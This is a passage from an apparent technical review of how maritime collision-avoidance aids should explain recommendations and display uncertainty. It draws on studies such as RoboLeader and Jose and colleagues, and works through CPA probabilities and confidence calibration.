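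Madsen and colleagues also noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. This is a worrying side effect because the layers are meant to help people question the system. An officer who sees a clear simulation of the ship passing safely behind another may feel that somebody has already done the thinking. The simulation also contains all the system's assumptions, so if one of them is that B will stay stopped, the simulation will show B staying stopped.

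### RoboLeader and the cost of an ambiguous detail

An army study gives stronger reason for caution, because it measured how often people followed wrong advice. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested RoboLeader, a software agent that recommends route changes for a three-vehicle convoy. In the first experiment, 60 people aged 18 to 32 each ran three missions of about half an hour. RoboLeader made six recommendations per mission, two of them wrong. Participants could recognise the wrong ones from map symbols and messages from a commander. Meanwhile, they had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions about the mission.

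In one study, researchers divided participants into three groups of 20. The first group saw only the recommendation. The second also saw the reason for it, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third saw both, along with the age of the underlying information, for example one, four or six hours.

| Display | Wrong recommendations followed, out of 6 | Correct decisions, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 14.1 |
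| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 15.7 |
| Recommendation, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 14.7 |

Giving the reason reduced commission errors by about two-thirds, but adding the age of the information undid most of that improvement. The difference in total correct decisions between the last two groups is small enough to be due to chance, so the evidence that adding the age did harm comes from the cases where the recommendation was wrong.

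Wright and colleagues think this short, truthful item led participants to defer to the agent because they were unsure what to make of it. Participants learned that a report was four hours old, but not how quickly such reports go out of date or whether RoboLeader had allowed for the delay. This is their interpretation. The researchers asked participants about the reasoning behind their choices, but the three groups' scores on those questions did not differ significantly.

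In the same experiment, the group that saw the age of the information scored higher than the reason-only group on questions about what was around them, even though it followed more wrong advice. The researchers suspect that these participants had shifted their attention from the route decisions to the surroundings. Because a display can improve one part of situation awareness while reliance gets worse, designers should be careful about how they judge a layer and should not treat the 34-navigator result as proof of calibrated reliance.

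The group that saw only the recommendation and the reason made the fewest commission errors, but gave RoboLeader the lowest combined ratings for usability and trust. A company that chose between the displays based on user ratings would therefore have rejected the one with the fewest commission errors.

In a second experiment, participants could see the hazards on both the current route and the proposed alternative, and RoboLeader's explanations listed each hazard and how much weight it carried. Here, access to the agent's reasoning had little effect on how often people followed wrong advice. The most detailed explanations again appeared to encourage complacency, as participants performed worse and decided faster. Wright and colleagues suggest that giving operators more information about the environment may offset some of the harm from ambiguous explanations.

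Several differences could explain why transparency looks better in the maritime experiment. The navigators were trained in the task and had to interpret the system, while the RoboLeader participants were young adults with about an hour and a half of training and other work to do at the same time. The navigators also already knew what their extra information, such as a give-way label or a CPA, meant for their job. Most importantly, the two studies measured different outcomes. More transparency might help people understand a system and still leave them too ready to accept its mistakes, and neither experiment rules this out for ships' officers.

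A display should state what a detail means for the decision. "AIS report 3 minutes old" doesn't do this, and neither does RoboLeader's time label. At 12 knots a ship covers 0.6 miles in three minutes, which is more than the CPA limit in the example. "AIS report 3 minutes old; A has moved about 0.6 miles since" takes a moment longer to read, but the officer can compare 0.6 miles directly with the CPA. A designer who cannot work out what a detail means for the decision has good reason to keep it off the first layer.

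### Fixed, on-request and adaptive layers

A fixed display always shows the same layers, so officers learn where everything is, and a warning can reach someone who was not looking for it. But the display is also cluttered. An officer on a quiet ocean passage does not need eight sensor readings for every distant ship, and may stop reading the panel altogether, as the officers of the Royal Majesty stopped noticing the letters on their GPS receiver.

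Many officers would probably welcome layers they can open on request. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) showed four experienced officers a display that compared the system's manoeuvre with alternatives. In a simple encounter, one officer paid little attention to the explanations because the planned track on the map was enough. Another thought they could be useful and even save time when several ships were involved. The four disagreed about when explanations should appear, and Jose and colleagues suggest letting the supervisor ask for them.

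This is weak evidence for hiding information, though. The explanations were always on screen, so the study could not show whether officers would have opened them. The simulated system also had perfect data on the other ships' positions, which removed the main reason to look at sensor data.

There seem to be no published figures on how often ships' officers open a hidden layer. The nearest evidence is discouraging, because in the life-support simulation that Manzey and colleagues used, most of those who accepted a wrong diagnosis had not checked the hidden readings properly. An officer who opens the sensor layer for one recommendation in ten will miss any fault that appears only there during the other nine, however good the layer is. Designers could collect the missing figures with little extra effort by logging every opening during simulator trials, including trials with a planted sensor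 fault. If no officer opens the layer during the fault, the layer has failed, even if they all say afterwards that they were glad to have it.

With adaptive layers, the system adjusts how much it shows and when. Zhang and colleagues propose estimating the operator's state in real time and using that estimate to control the content and timing of explanations. The measures they review include recordings of brain activity. The aim is sensible because a badly timed explanation may add to the operator's load, as *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* also notes. The proposal has not yet been tested.

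A display that simplifies itself when an operator is busy might remove the reasoning just when it is most useful. Operators are busiest in complex traffic, which is where the 34 navigators gained most in understanding from transparency and where one of Jose's officers wanted explanations. But reading the reasoning takes time, and a busy officer has little of it. Nobody has yet shown how much reasoning a busy operator should see, and the right amount may well differ between an open-sea encounter and a harbour approach.

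It seems safer to let the situation trigger the change, using a few fixed rules that officers can learn. For example, the sensor layer could open whenever radar and AIS positions differ by more than a set distance, or when the ship loses its satellite signal. The new information should always appear in the same place, and the officer should be able to close it. These rules will miss faults that the system cannot detect. If the software has merged two vessels into one track, it detects no conflict and the layer stays closed. The officer should therefore also be able to open every layer at any time, and should do so regularly, perhaps at each change of watch.

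For a bridge aid, a reasonable starting point is a short permanent layer showing the planned action, the main reason for it, the assumption most likely to fail and one line on sensor health. The fuller analysis and the list of detected objects can open on request, and should open automatically when sensors conflict. Each item on the permanent layer needs a clear justification, because officers will read a short display more reliably than a long one.

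Other operators need a different first layer. A remote operator cannot look out of the window, so the delay on the video link and the age of the picture should always be visible. A vessel traffic controller watches dozens of ships and steers none of them, so the first layer would be a short ranked list of where to look, with the reason for each entry. A naval watchkeeper may need to see the source of each track at all times, because a vessel known only from its own AIS broadcast could be somewhere else.

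## Explaining a recommendation so that it can be checked

The permanent layer has room for only one main reason, so the designer has to choose one that the officer can check. "Turn to starboard; A's bearing has changed by only 2 degrees in ten minutes" gives the officer something to check with a compass, while "Turn to starboard; collision risk high" adds almost nothing to the advice.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. Its clearest example is software that decides whether a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, the user must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the software also draws the path, the user can trace it in seconds. Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from published experiments. In all five where the explanation let people check the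 answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the person and the AI did just as well together when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

The theory fits the results well, though Fok and Weld were classifying experiments whose results were already known. It also has a limit at sea, because an officer can check where ship A is now, but nobody can verify in advance that it will hold its course.

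### Scores, rules and text

The right kind of explanation depends first on what the officer wants to know. The main options for the crossing described earlier are as follows.

| Officer's question | Explanation | Example | What the officer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What influenced the software most? | Feature scores | "Distance to A 0.6; speed of A 0.3; depth 0.1" | Very little |
| Who has to give way? | Rule citation | "Rule 15: A is crossing from starboard" | A's bearing and, at night, its red sidelight |
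| What is happening? | Text reason | "A is on a nearly steady bearing and will pass within 0.3 miles" | Compass bearings; CPA on the radar |
| Why this and not something else? | Contrast | "CPA with A is 1.4 miles, instead of 0.28 on the present course" | Both manoeuvres in a simulation |

Feature scores show how strongly each factor influenced a result. They can help an engineer find out why software behaves oddly, but an officer can't check a score of 0.6 against anything visible from the bridge. The mock assistant in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* gave such scores. Seafarers and nautical students, about half of them captains or watch officers, answered the survey between December 2025 and April 2026. They found the output easy to understand. Their average agreement with "I had difficulties understanding the assistant's output"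 was only 1.7 on a five-point scale.

The survey's second situation was deliberately ambiguous, with four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy close by. Trust in the assistant was almost the same as in the first, simpler situation, though respondents seemed slightly more willing to change their plans. Because the assistant was always right, the survey could not show whether the scores would have helped anyone spot bad advice. It does show that people can find an explanation clear without having any way to test it. Only 66 of the 166 people who opened the survey finished it.

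Explanations that cite rules are much easier to test, and officers already know the rules. El-Mihoub, Tholen and colleagues propose writing the COLREGs as logical statements so that software can derive a recommendation and a readable explanation from them. This would be useful because breaches of the COLREGs were the largest contributing factor in an analysis of 513 collisions cited by Zhang and colleagues.

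However, Zhang and colleagues point out that terms in the rules such as "safe distance" have no standard numerical definition, so software that cites a rule has also applied a number that somebody chose. The citation should include that number, as in "Rule 15; risk of collision because CPA is below 0.5 miles." *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) notes that the rules do not explicitly address encounters among more than two vessels. An officer may have to give way to one ship while holding course for another, and citing both rules correctly doesn't settle what to do. Even with two ships, the one that should hold its course must act if the other does not do enough to avoid a collision, so "Rule 17: hold course" needs a condition, such as the distance at which the officer should act.

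Written reasons are the most flexible kind of explanation and probably the riskiest. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time, and some also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully change. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive texts made people slower and worse at telling good predictions from bad ones.

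Experience with AI may affect which explanation format most often misleads people. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI suggestion and could then switch. People without AI experience switched to a wrong suggestion most often with text (73.3%), while people with AI experience did so most often with bar charts (59.0%).

None of these participants were mariners, and an officer can check a statement about a ship's bearing far more easily than a student can check a forecast of somebody's exam result. But this only helps if the explanation makes a specific claim. An officer can check "A is on a nearly steady bearing", while "the situation is developing unfavourably" sounds like something an experienced officer would say but is too vague to check.

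### Comparing the manoeuvre with an alternative

People who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened instead of something else. For example, an officer who sees a recommended turn may wonder why the software did not recommend holding course or slowing down. Jose and colleagues built their explanations to answer this kind of question.

Their planner gives every possible manoeuvre a cost for each of several things it should avoid, adds the costs up and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total:

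total cost of *m* = *f*₁(*m*) + *f*₂(*m*) + … + *f*ₙ(*m*)

The planner has seven cost terms. One is for collision risk and two are for compliance with the COLREGs. The other four are for departing from the autopilot's planned speed and course, and for changing the previous speed and course.

1. The software simulates the traffic ahead in five-second steps, rerunning the planner each time, until the planner first departs from the autopilot's course or speed. This gives the supervisor some warning before the manoeuvre starts.
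2. It takes the chosen manoeuvre and two others for comparison. One is simply staying on the original route. The other is the cheapest manoeuvre with some feature an officer might have in mind, such as a turn to port or a lower speed.
3. For each comparison, it subtracts the alternative's costs from those of the chosen manoeuvre, one by one, and keeps only the costs on which the chosen manoeuvre is better.
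4. From these it selects the cost with the largest improvement.
5. It replaces the cost, which means little to a navigator, with a related measure. Collision risk becomes a CPA, for example, and a compliance cost becomes a rule number.
6. It puts the measure into a sentence template and displays the result beside the manoeuvre.

Suppose that in the crossing the planner assigns the following costs. The numbers are invented, and the slower speed is 6 knots.

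| Cost | Turn 30° to starboard (chosen) | Hold course | Slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Rule compliance | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Course change | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed change | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| **Total** | **5** | **10** | **7** |

Compared with holding course, the turn is better by 7 on collision risk and by 1 on rule compliance, and worse by 3 on course change. The explanation is therefore about collision risk: "Turning gives a CPA of 1.4 miles with A, instead of 0.28." It omits the course change because step 3 discards every criterion on which the chosen manoeuvre is worse.

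This makes the explanation one-sided by design. The chosen manoeuvre has the lowest total, so it must do better on at least one cost than any alternative with a higher total. The method can therefore always produce a point in favour of the planner's choice, even when the choice is bad. Jose and colleagues keep to one cost to avoid overloading the supervisor, which is reasonable, but a few more words would be enough to add the largest cost that counts against the choice, as in "CPA with A 1.4 miles instead of 0.28; CPA with B falls from 1.0 to 0.6."

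The alternative with which a recommendation is compared matters just as much. Almost any avoiding manoeuvre looks good compared with holding course. Compared with slowing down, the turn's only advantage is avoiding a change of speed, so the explanation would be "Turning avoids slowing by 6 knots." If the ship could slow down at once, it would pass 1.8 miles from A and 1.0 mile from B, farther from both than if it turned. A large ship loses speed slowly, so the officer might still prefer to turn, but would know that the turn's purpose is to avoid slowing down.

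This comparison also shows how much the recommendation depends on the weights that the planner's designers gave to the costs. If they had weighted course changes twice as heavily, the turn's cost would be 8 and the planner would recommend slowing down instead, with an equally fluent explanation. An officer who sees only the explanation learns the planner's objective but cannot tell that a different weighting would have reversed the advice.

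### Four officers and a declined manoeuvre

Four officers tried the display of Jose and colleagues. Each watched videos of four encounters in calm water, with the option to pause and rewind, and accepted or declined the manoeuvre proposed in each. All four accepted it in both single-ship encounters. One officer declined it in the last trial, where the boat had to give way to one vessel and hold its course for another.

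In the third trial, the boat was meeting two vessels head-on, and three of the four officers declined the advice. They wanted to contact the other vessels and then choose a manoeuvre that would break one of the COLREGs. The planner had no cost for what the ships might agree by radio, so comparing its costs could not have addressed these officers' reasons for declining. The officer who accepted the advice said that seeing the alternative had helped with the decision.

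The study did not score the decisions, so we cannot tell whether the three officers were right. It also had no group without explanations, so it does not show that the explanations improved anyone's judgement. The officers rated the comparisons as useful for understanding the system, but were less sure that they had enough information to accept or reject a manoeuvre, and their answers suggested some extra workload. Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves. That seems the best improvement to make, because the comparison would then use the alternative they are considering instead of the software's guess at it. One officer also remarked that ships rarely slow down to avoid each other, so a system that always offered a lower speed as the alternative would often show officers an option they were not considering.

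### How a false track produces a convincing explanation

Outside a simulation with perfect data, planners work from tracks that can be wrong or entirely false.

Suppose that A does not exist and someone is broadcasting its AIS messages from the shore. The planner receives the same position, course and speed as before, so it calculates the same costs and recommends the same turn. It also produces the same explanation, and the arithmetic in it is correct. Holding course would bring the officer's ship within 0.28 miles of the false position, and Rule 15 would apply to a ship that was there. If the officer checks the manoeuvre in a simulation, the simulation shows A passing safely ahead, because it uses the same track. But the turn takes the officer's ship closer to B, which does exist.

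The explanation may even become more convincing as the false track becomes more alarming. If the broadcaster moves A so that its CPA is almost zero, the collision cost of holding course rises and the contrast with the turn looks stronger, but the size of that contrast does not reflect the quality of the data behind it.

The explanation should therefore include the source of the position it depends on, for example "CPA with A 1.4 miles instead of 0.28. A's position from AIS only." Rule citations and text reasons should also include the source of any position they depend on.

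Naming the sources can also make people more likely to follow wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI concluded from each source separately. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed, so agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. Participants who could see that the sources agreed still followed the advice more often, including when it was wrong. Seeing that the sources disagreed did not change participants' decisions.

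Written explanations also led people to follow the advice more often. This improved their accuracy, as expected with an AI that is right three times out of four, but they did not get better at catching its mistakes.

At sea, agreement between radar and AIS is normally good evidence, but "Three sources agree" could be misleading if all three use GNSS. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate results only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the advice. The explanation is important because their participants ignored disagreement when they saw it. A message such as "Radar shows nothing at A's position, so A may not exist" would be harder to ignore than two symbols that do not match.

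### Language models that describe hazards

Collision-avoidance software generally works with positions, speeds and rules. It may treat a buoy carrying a diver's flag as a small object to pass at a modest distance, even though the flag means people may be underwater. Vision-language models, which take images and produce text, can recognise and describe this sort of hazard.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes Semantic Lookout, a system that uses foundation models to choose a vessel's manoeuvre between an alarm and a remote operator's takeover. The system draws several numbered paths over open water on a camera image. The model picks a path or chooses to stop, and gives a short reason. The vessel then carries out the manoeuvre until the operator overrides it. This goes beyond decision support, but the operator has the same problem of judging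 the model's reasons.

The researchers tested the models on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire or an unusual sign. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 by comparing them with descriptions written by people. Half of each score was for recognising the hazard, a quarter for saying why it mattered and a quarter for the proposed action. The best models scored about 0.87 but took 30 to 60 seconds. A faster model scored 0.83 and took less than six seconds.

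Poor answers were most common for scenes with diver's flags, where about 64% of answers were in the worst quarter overall, compared with about 1% for fires. Even in the poor answers, the proposed action tended to score higher than hazard recognition. A model that had missed the flag could still recommend slowing down and keeping clear, which is sensible almost anywhere in a harbour, and an operator might then assume that the model had recognised a hazard.

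The models were also better at describing a scene than at choosing what to do about it. The best-performing model picked a path that human raters considered acceptable in 68% of scenes. Always stopping would have been acceptable in 45%, and always taking the path furthest to starboard in 50%. These figures are rough because there were only 40 scenes. Current models may well be faster and miss fewer flags than these ones from 2025, but a fluent explanation still wouldn't prove that the chosen path was good.

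In a trial on the water, one explanation began "Blue-white 'A' flag on buoy starboard". This is a good pattern for text explanations because it states what the hazard is and where to look for it. The five operators in the trial wanted short text, the hazard marked on the camera image, and the time the system had last detected it. Requiring the model to mark the object would help expose generic answers, since a model that has not found a flag has nothing to mark. It would not help when the model detects no hazard and gives no warning.

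Delay was the main practical problem. The model used on the water took about 30 seconds, during which a ship at 12 knots travels about 185 metres.

### Traffic, time and what officers can learn beforehand

An explanation is only useful if the officer has time to read it, check it and still act. In the crossing, delaying the turn by about six minutes reduces the resulting CPA from 1.4 miles to 1.0. After a delay of about 12 minutes, the same turn no longer keeps A outside the half-mile limit. Taking compass bearings for ten minutes would use most of that time, whereas reading the CPA from the radar takes seconds. The display should suggest a check that fits the time available.

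With one other ship and plenty of time, the planned track and the CPA may be enough, as one of Jose's officers found. With several ships, a comparison with the officer's preferred alternative seems more useful, because the officer must choose between manoeuvres that each have some drawback. When only a minute or two remains, there is no time for either, so the display should give the action and one visible fact, and leave the rest for a review afterwards. Christensen and colleagues cite early experiments on highly automated inland vessels in which taking control could be expected to take more than 20 seconds, even in simplified situations.

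Some explanation can also be given before the watch begins, when it takes no time away from it. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) tested this with a simplified collision-avoidance game. In the first experiment, 72 psychology students used an aid called Caskade that recommended turning left or right. They learned beforehand that it took account of how far apart the ships would pass, how far their own ship would leave its route, and the collision regulations. Four of its 32 recommendations to turn were wrong.

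Pharmer and colleagues compared the results with an earlier study in which the aid did not consider the regulations. Students in the new experiment followed 72% of the aid's recommendations to turn, up from 66%. The increase came mainly from left turns, which went against the rules the students had learned. Presumably they were more willing to accept an exception once they knew the aid had taken the rule into account. They also followed wrong advice less often, 68% of the time instead of 85%.

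These figures are encouraging, but they don't show that the explanation was responsible. The aid's algorithm had changed along with the instructions, and no group used the new algorithm without the new instructions. The paper is also inconsistent in places. It gives the earlier rate for left turns as 63% in one passage and 48% in another. The rate in the new experiment was 61%, so it is unclear whether it rose. The discussion of the first experiment reports improved safety, but the general discussion reports no improvement. The students also followed 72% of correct recommendations and 68% of wrong ones, so they hardly distinguished between the two.

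The second experiment had a proper comparison, because all 56 students knew what the aid took into account but only half also saw how confident it was in each recommendation. This time, eight of the 32 recommendations to turn were wrong. Students followed 61% of the wrong ones if they saw the confidence figures and 51% if they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The figures had no clear effect on how often students followed correct advice, how safely they manoeuvred or how much they trusted the aid.

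The displayed confidence figures may be part of the reason. On the hardest problems, the aid was wrong 41% of the time and displayed a confidence of 65 to 69%. On the easiest, it was never wrong and displayed 75 to 80%. Students would have had to infer this large difference in accuracy from a drop of about ten points in confidence.

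## Showing how uncertain the system is

Students in that experiment saw one confidence figure for the whole recommendation. An officer who reads "67% confident" cannot tell whether the uncertainty arises because the radar has tracked the other ship too briefly, because the software has failed to identify the type of vessel, or because the ship might turn. The officer would wait for more radar sweeps in the first case, pick up the binoculars in the second and leave a wider margin in the third.

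### Four kinds of uncertainty

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review by the US National Academies, describes a scheme by Endsley and Jones that separates uncertainty about the data, what the data mean, what will happen next and whether an action will work. For a ship, the first is uncertainty about measurements, the second about identity and intent, and the third about the future. The fourth combines all three. Uncertainty about whether the system's assumptions fit the situation at all should be a separate category.

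| Kind | Question on the bridge | Can software compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Where is the other ship, and how fast is it moving? | Yes, from known sensor errors and the scatter of successive echoes |
| Identity and intent | Is it fishing? Does it mean to give way? | Partly; vessel type is easier than intent |
| Future | Will it hold its course for the next 18 minutes? | Partly, from records of how ships in the area usually move |
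| Model fit | Do the assumptions behind the other figures hold tonight? | Not in general; software can only look for warning signs |

Software that recognises vessels in camera images can produce probabilities such as "fishing vessel 60%, small cargo ship 30%, other 10%". These are useful if the software learned from many similar images. Intent is much harder to estimate. To calculate the chance that a vessel is smuggling, the designer would need records of many similar vessels that show whether each one was later found to be smuggling, and such records are usually scarce. A percentage for intent may therefore be little more than an analyst's guess.

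Model fit is the most difficult of the four, because the software would have to calculate it with the same model that is in doubt. The National Academies point out that some AI systems cannot detect when they are near their limits, and call for research on how to make those limits visible to users.

### Calculating the chance of a close pass

Measurement uncertainty is the easiest to work through. Suppose the officer's ship is heading north at 10 knots. Another ship, 6 nautical miles ahead and 0.5 miles to port, is heading south at 10 knots, so the two are closing at 20 knots. With east first and north second, the relative position is **r** = (−0.5, 6) and the relative velocity is **v** = (0, −20). Then

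TCPA = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|² = 120 / 400 = 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes

CPA = |**v** × **r**| / |**v**| = 10 / 20 = 0.5 miles

where **v** × **r** means *v*ₓ*r*ᵧ − *v*ᵧ*r*ₓ. This gives the same CPA as the formula used earlier, but is easier to work with when the velocity is uncertain.

Now suppose that the estimate of the other ship's sideways relative speed has a standard deviation of 1 knot, and its sideways position one of 0.05 miles. (If errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them are smaller than one standard deviation.) Over 0.3 hours, an error of 1 knot grows to 0.3 miles. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation of the passing distance is

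σ = √((0.3 × 1)² + 0.05²) = 0.304 miles

The chance of passing within 0.3 miles on either side is the part of the bell curve between −0.3 and 0.3, when the curve is centred on 0.5:

P = Φ((0.3 − 0.5) / σ) − Φ((−0.3 − 0.5) / σ) = 0.255 − 0.004, or about 25%

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

When the other ship is only 2 miles ahead, with the same estimates of its sideways position and speed, the CPA is still 0.5 miles. But TCPA is now 6 minutes, so the speed error has less time to affect the predicted position. σ falls to 0.112 miles and the chance of a close pass to about 4%. A display that shows only "CPA 0.5" would look the same in both cases, although a close pass is more than six times as likely in the first.

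Nearly all of the uncertainty at 6 miles comes from velocity. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) likewise finds that velocity errors strongly influence the distribution of closest-approach distances. A more precise position fix would therefore hardly help this officer, but a few more minutes of tracking would.

A standard deviation of 1 knot is realistic for a ship the radar has only just begun to track. IMO's *Performance Standards for Automatic Radar Plotting Aids (ARPAs)* (1995) include a similar test, with a target 8 miles dead ahead closing at 20 knots. After one minute of steady tracking, the equipment should give the target's relative course to within 11 degrees and its CPA to within 1.6 miles, with 95% probability. After three minutes, the limits are 3 degrees and 0.5 miles. At 20 knots, those course errors amount to standard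 deviations of roughly 1.9 and 0.5 knots in sideways speed. If the estimated CPA stayed at 0.5 miles, the chance of a close pass in the 6-mile example would be about 28% with the one-minute error and 12% with the three-minute error. Newer radars must meet a tighter three-minute CPA limit of 0.3 miles.

### How the percentage can mislead

A low probability does not always mean the situation is safe. If the standard deviation of the sideways speed were 10 knots, the chance of passing within 0.3 miles would be only 8%. The figure would be low because the officer would know almost nothing about where the other ship was going, and the ship could pass almost anywhere. The display should therefore show the probability together with the spread of possible passing distances, or at least with how long the radar has tracked the ship.

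Showing separate ranges for CPA and TCPA can also mislead. Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues (2026) show in *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach* that ranges calculated independently lose the connection between distance and time. Suppose the closing speed in the example could be anything from 15 to 25 knots, and the sideways speed up to 1 knot either way. TCPA then lies between 14 and 24 minutes and CPA between 0.1 and 0.9 miles. An officer who reads both ranges might fear a pass at 0.1 miles in 14 minutes, but a pass that close requires the slowest closing speed, so it would be 24 minutes away. At the fastest closing speed, the ships pass at least 0.26 miles apart. Dietrich and colleagues preserve the connection between distance and time by calculating which of a vessel's possible velocities would lead to a collision.

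Software may also discard the uncertainty before the officer sees it. The planner in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) allows for errors in other vessels' positions and velocities, but only for vessels whose predicted CPA and TCPA are below set limits. If a planner compares only its best estimate with a limit of 0.3 miles, it will ignore the ship in the example, despite the 25% chance of a close pass. The limit should apply to the probability, or to the lower end of the range.

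Most importantly, the 25% covers only measurement error. If the other ship turns 10 degrees towards the officer's track at the start, CPA falls from 0.5 miles to about 0.02, which is practically a collision. The calculation excludes such turns because it assumes that both ships hold their course and speed. To include them, the designer would have to estimate how often ships turn in such encounters, which depends on the waters and the traffic. A display that leaves them out should state the condition: "25% chance of passing within 0.3 miles if neither ship turns."

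### Checking confidence calibration

Confidence calibration is the agreement between a system's stated probabilities and how often it is right. An evaluator checks it by grouping many past predictions by stated probability and counting how many in each group were correct. The aid that Pharmer and colleagues gave their students is a convenient example because they published the error rates they had programmed into it.

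| Stated confidence | Recommendations to turn | Correct | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–69% | 12 | 7 | 58% |
| 70–74% | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| 75–80% | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The aid was overconfident on hard problems, about right on moderate ones and much too modest on easy ones. A common summary is the average gap between stated and observed accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

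average gap = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |stated accuracyₖ − observed accuracyₖ|

If we take the middle of each confidence range as the stated accuracy, the gap here is about 10 percentage points. Comparing only the overall figures would not have revealed it, because the aid's average confidence was 72% and it was right 75% of the time.

A table with so few cases would be weak evidence about a real aid. To measure an accuracy of about 67% to within three points either way, an evaluator needs more than 900 cases in that group alone. Maritime aids are also harder to evaluate because officers act on the predictions. If a display shows a 25% chance of a close pass and the officer turns away, the close pass does not happen and the prediction looks too pessimistic. The evaluator can compare predictions with outcomes in a simulator, where nobody has to intervene, or use recorded encounters in which neither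 ship manoeuvred. However, the recorded encounters are a biased sample because officers are more likely to manoeuvre when a situation looks dangerous.

To be useful, confidence figures must be well calibrated and also higher for good advice than for bad. An aid that is right 75% of the time and displays "75%" beside every recommendation is perfectly calibrated, but the figures do not help the officer decide which recommendations to doubt. Calibration holds only for conditions like those of the test, so a calibration table compiled in open water with accurate AIS reports is of little use in a crowded strait where somebody is jamming GPS.

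### Five ways to show the same risk

The designer could show the uncertainty about the ship at 6 miles in at least five formats. The band and the ellipse below are drawn to contain the true value 95% of the time.

| Format | What the officer would see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "25% chance of passing within 0.3 miles" | Looks more exact than it is |
| Words | "May pass close" | Officers may disagree about how likely "may" is |
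| Band | A strip along the predicted path, reaching from 1.1 miles to port to 0.1 miles to starboard at the closest point | Suggests that every part of the strip is equally likely |
| Ellipse | An oval about 1.5 miles wide around the ship's predicted position in 18 minutes | Shows only one moment |
| Ranked alternatives | "Passes to port, beyond 0.3 miles: 74%. Passes within 0.3 miles: 25%. Passes to starboard, beyond 0.3 miles: under 1%" | Takes longest to read; officers may stop at the first line |

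The ellipse is wider than the band because it has to allow for errors along the ship's path as well as across it.

Designers tend to overestimate how well people read numbers. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) reviews research showing that people give too little weight to changes near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 55% hardly changes the odds, but a rise from 95% to 99% changes them from 19 to 1 to 99 to 1. An officer on the bridge might treat a 1% and a 5% chance of a close pass as much the same, although the second is five times as likely.

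In several studies that Cha and colleagues cite, people given numerical probabilities made no better decisions than people given verbal descriptions, and sometimes made worse ones. One explanation is that people sort probabilities into a few categories anyway. If so, replacing numbers with three or four well-chosen words may lose little useful information, provided that operators learn a fixed meaning for each word in training and every decision aid on the ship uses the words the same way.

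The evidence for showing uncertainty as a picture is the most relevant to maritime operators. A submarine that only listens can measure the bearing of a noise but not its distance, so the officer has to judge when the estimated position is good enough to act on. In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014) tested 15 US submarine officers with a simulated combat system that showed uncertainty either as a table of possible solutions or spatially, including as an area on the map. The officers were more accurate with the spatial display, though the difference was significant only for the eight who did not teach this kind of task. With the spatial display, those eight performed almost as well as the experts who did teach it. Kirschenbaum and colleagues think the display spared them from having to turn numbers into a mental picture.

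In an earlier experiment, Kirschenbaum and Arruda (1994) gave submarine commanders eight simulated scenarios, four with a verbal description of the uncertainty and four with a graphic. The graphic improved range estimates only when the ocean was noisy and the system had modelled the environment properly. A graphic therefore seems most valuable when the uncertainty is large, and may not help at all when the underlying model is wrong.

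Whether two ships will pass too close is also a spatial question, so a band or ellipse on the radar picture should suit it better than a number in a side panel. But people often compare the centres of two shapes and ignore their spread. An officer might see the middle of the band half a mile to port and overlook that its edge crosses the ship's own track. Marking the part of the band within the 0.3-mile limit would make this harder to miss.

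Uncertainty about an object's identity may need to be shown differently. Cha and colleagues describe an experiment by Finger and Bisantz in which people had to decide whether an icon stood for a friendly or a hostile object. The display showed uncertainty by degrading the icon. People did better with the degraded icon alone than with the degraded icon and probabilities together.

Ranked alternatives have a more mixed record. In two experiments funded by the US Department of Defense, also in Cha and colleagues, software recommended a plan for uncrewed vehicles and offered a second choice. The second choice was better in three-eighths of the trials because of reports the software had not received. In the second experiment, people did best when the display marked what the software was uncertain about and gave the reason in a line of text. In a separate study, where people monitored a small robot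 that accompanied soldiers, predictions of what would happen improved situation awareness and trust, but the improvement disappeared when the display also showed how uncertain the predictions were. That display showed uncertainty with pale and solid squares and gave no written reason.

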